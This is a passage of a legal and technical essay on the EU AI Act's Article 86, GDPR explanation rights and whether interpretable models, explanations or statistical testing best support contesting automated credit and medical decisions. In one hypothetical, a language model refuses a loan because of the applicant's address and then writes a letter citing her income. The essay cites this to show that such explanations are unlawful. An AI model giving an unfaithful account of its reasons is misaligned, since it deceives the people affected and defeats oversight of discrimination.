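The starting date of Article 86 is hard to establish, but on the most direct reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, gave that date. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, under remedies, and the Omnibus did not postpone that chapter.

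It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies. A customer it refused could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The bank can also invoke Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus. Under that article, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would also exempt a credit-scoring system sold today from Article 86, unless its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The courts will probably have to settle this. Until then, people affected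 by fully automated decisions have a more secure claim under the GDPR.

### What a lawful explanation has to describe

These rules don't appear to require an explanation of how the network computes its output. The Court of Justice accepted that a statement of how different inputs would change the output could be enough, and that statement would be the same for the counting and negating networks in the earlier example. A person contesting a refusal rarely needs to know which of the two networks a bank uses.

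But the principles must be the ones that were applied, so a convincing but made-up explanation isn't lawful either. Suppose a language model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's address, then generates a letter that cites her income. The letter might be reasonable by ordinary banking standards. Hatherley and colleagues give a similar example of a manager who says he is turning down a project for lack of budget when he is protecting his own position. The budget may be a good justification, but finding more money wouldn't change his mind. Similarly, if the loan applicant raised her income, she would be refused again.

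An explanation therefore has to be faithful about which data affected the decision and how, even if it leaves out activations. Methods that change the input suit this well, though testing one change at a time can miss reasons that are each enough on their own, as with trust and urgency. If several changes would each have reversed the decision, the lender could truthfully mention only the one least embarrassing to itself, and the applicant might not learn of the one that showed discrimination.

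CK could not have checked an explanation herself, because she had only a refusal and a score that contradicted it. A court or supervisory authority with access to the system could run it on altered data to see whether the company's statement holds. For a language model, the court or authority would have to repeat each run several times.

### Replacing the model, explaining it or testing it

Rudin would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, and that any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong objection to a simple stand-in meant to represent the whole network, but it is weaker against a limited claim about one case. For example, "The call would have rejected this invoice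 without the remarks about trust and urgency" can be completely true without reproducing the network.

CK's case still favours Rudin. A credit score is often based on a table of facts about a person, and a lender could calculate it by adding up points for each fact. CK could then have seen her points, and an official could have checked them. The company might lose its trade secret, but protecting it is a commercial reason for complexity that doesn't help the customer. Hatherley and colleagues reply that transparent models can struggle to match the accuracy of opaque ones. Rudin disputes that this is generally true, especially for data in tables, so a lender should try a simple model before claiming that it needs a complicated one.

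In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants could follow the readable models but still missed large mistakes. An auditor with a week to study a scoring rule is better placed to catch its mistakes than a clerk with a minute per case, so readable models may help mostly by letting people fix them before anyone uses them.

Hatherley et al. defend explanations of opaque models in medicine. They argue that doctors don't describe their own mental processes accurately either, yet colleagues rely on what they say, and that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They recommend combining an explanation with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it tends to fail. In their view, opaque models pose several separate problems, and explanations help with some of them.

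This defence seems right about what is possible, and Senoner's radiologists are a good example. But it leaves each hospital to find out whether its explanations help, and the article doesn't discuss the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model. The comparison with doctors is also an argument against a lenient standard. A hospital can change one symptom and rerun a model in seconds, which nobody can do with a doctor's judgement. Since explanations are so easy to check, there is little excuse for relying on an unchecked one.

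Others would put the effort into measuring how well the system works. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, pointed out in 2017 that people often decide first and produce their reasons afterwards. He suggested that studying a system's outputs over many cases could reveal more than the explanations it gives. The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a related argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Hatherley and colleagues summarise her, opaque systems are thought to leave clinicians unable to justify accepting an answer, detect discrimination, or resolve a disagreement with the system. She argues that these problems can often be solved without interpreting the algorithm.

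She has a good case on discrimination. A single refusal may look reasonable, and only comparing many applicants will show that a lender refuses one group more often than others with similar finances. Similarly, a test of accuracy on patients over 80 would probably have exposed the fault in the biased model used in the clinicians' experiment before any clinician saw a highlighted bone.

Tests can also justify a default when a doctor and a model disagree. Suppose the model is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 95% of the time, the doctor 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

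$$\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}\approx0.68$$

The doctor should then usually defer to the model, even without an explanation. But if an explanation shows that the model didn't account for a drug the patient started yesterday, the 0.68 no longer applies to this patient. Test results describe a group of cases, and an explanation can show that a particular case doesn't belong to that group.

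Rare cases cause the most trouble for this approach. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ representative tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$. For 3,000 invoices that is 0.1%. But if only ten of those invoices were urgent duplicates from trusted suppliers, the limit for that group is about 26%. The company could test a few hundred more of them, but it first has to realise that the group is worth testing. Even an uncertain explanation of one wrong payment can help it realise this.

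Dun & Bradstreet could not have met its obligation to CK by showing that its scores were accurate in tests. Even if they had been right for 98% of customers, she would still have needed to know which of her data led to the refusal, in case any of it was wrong.
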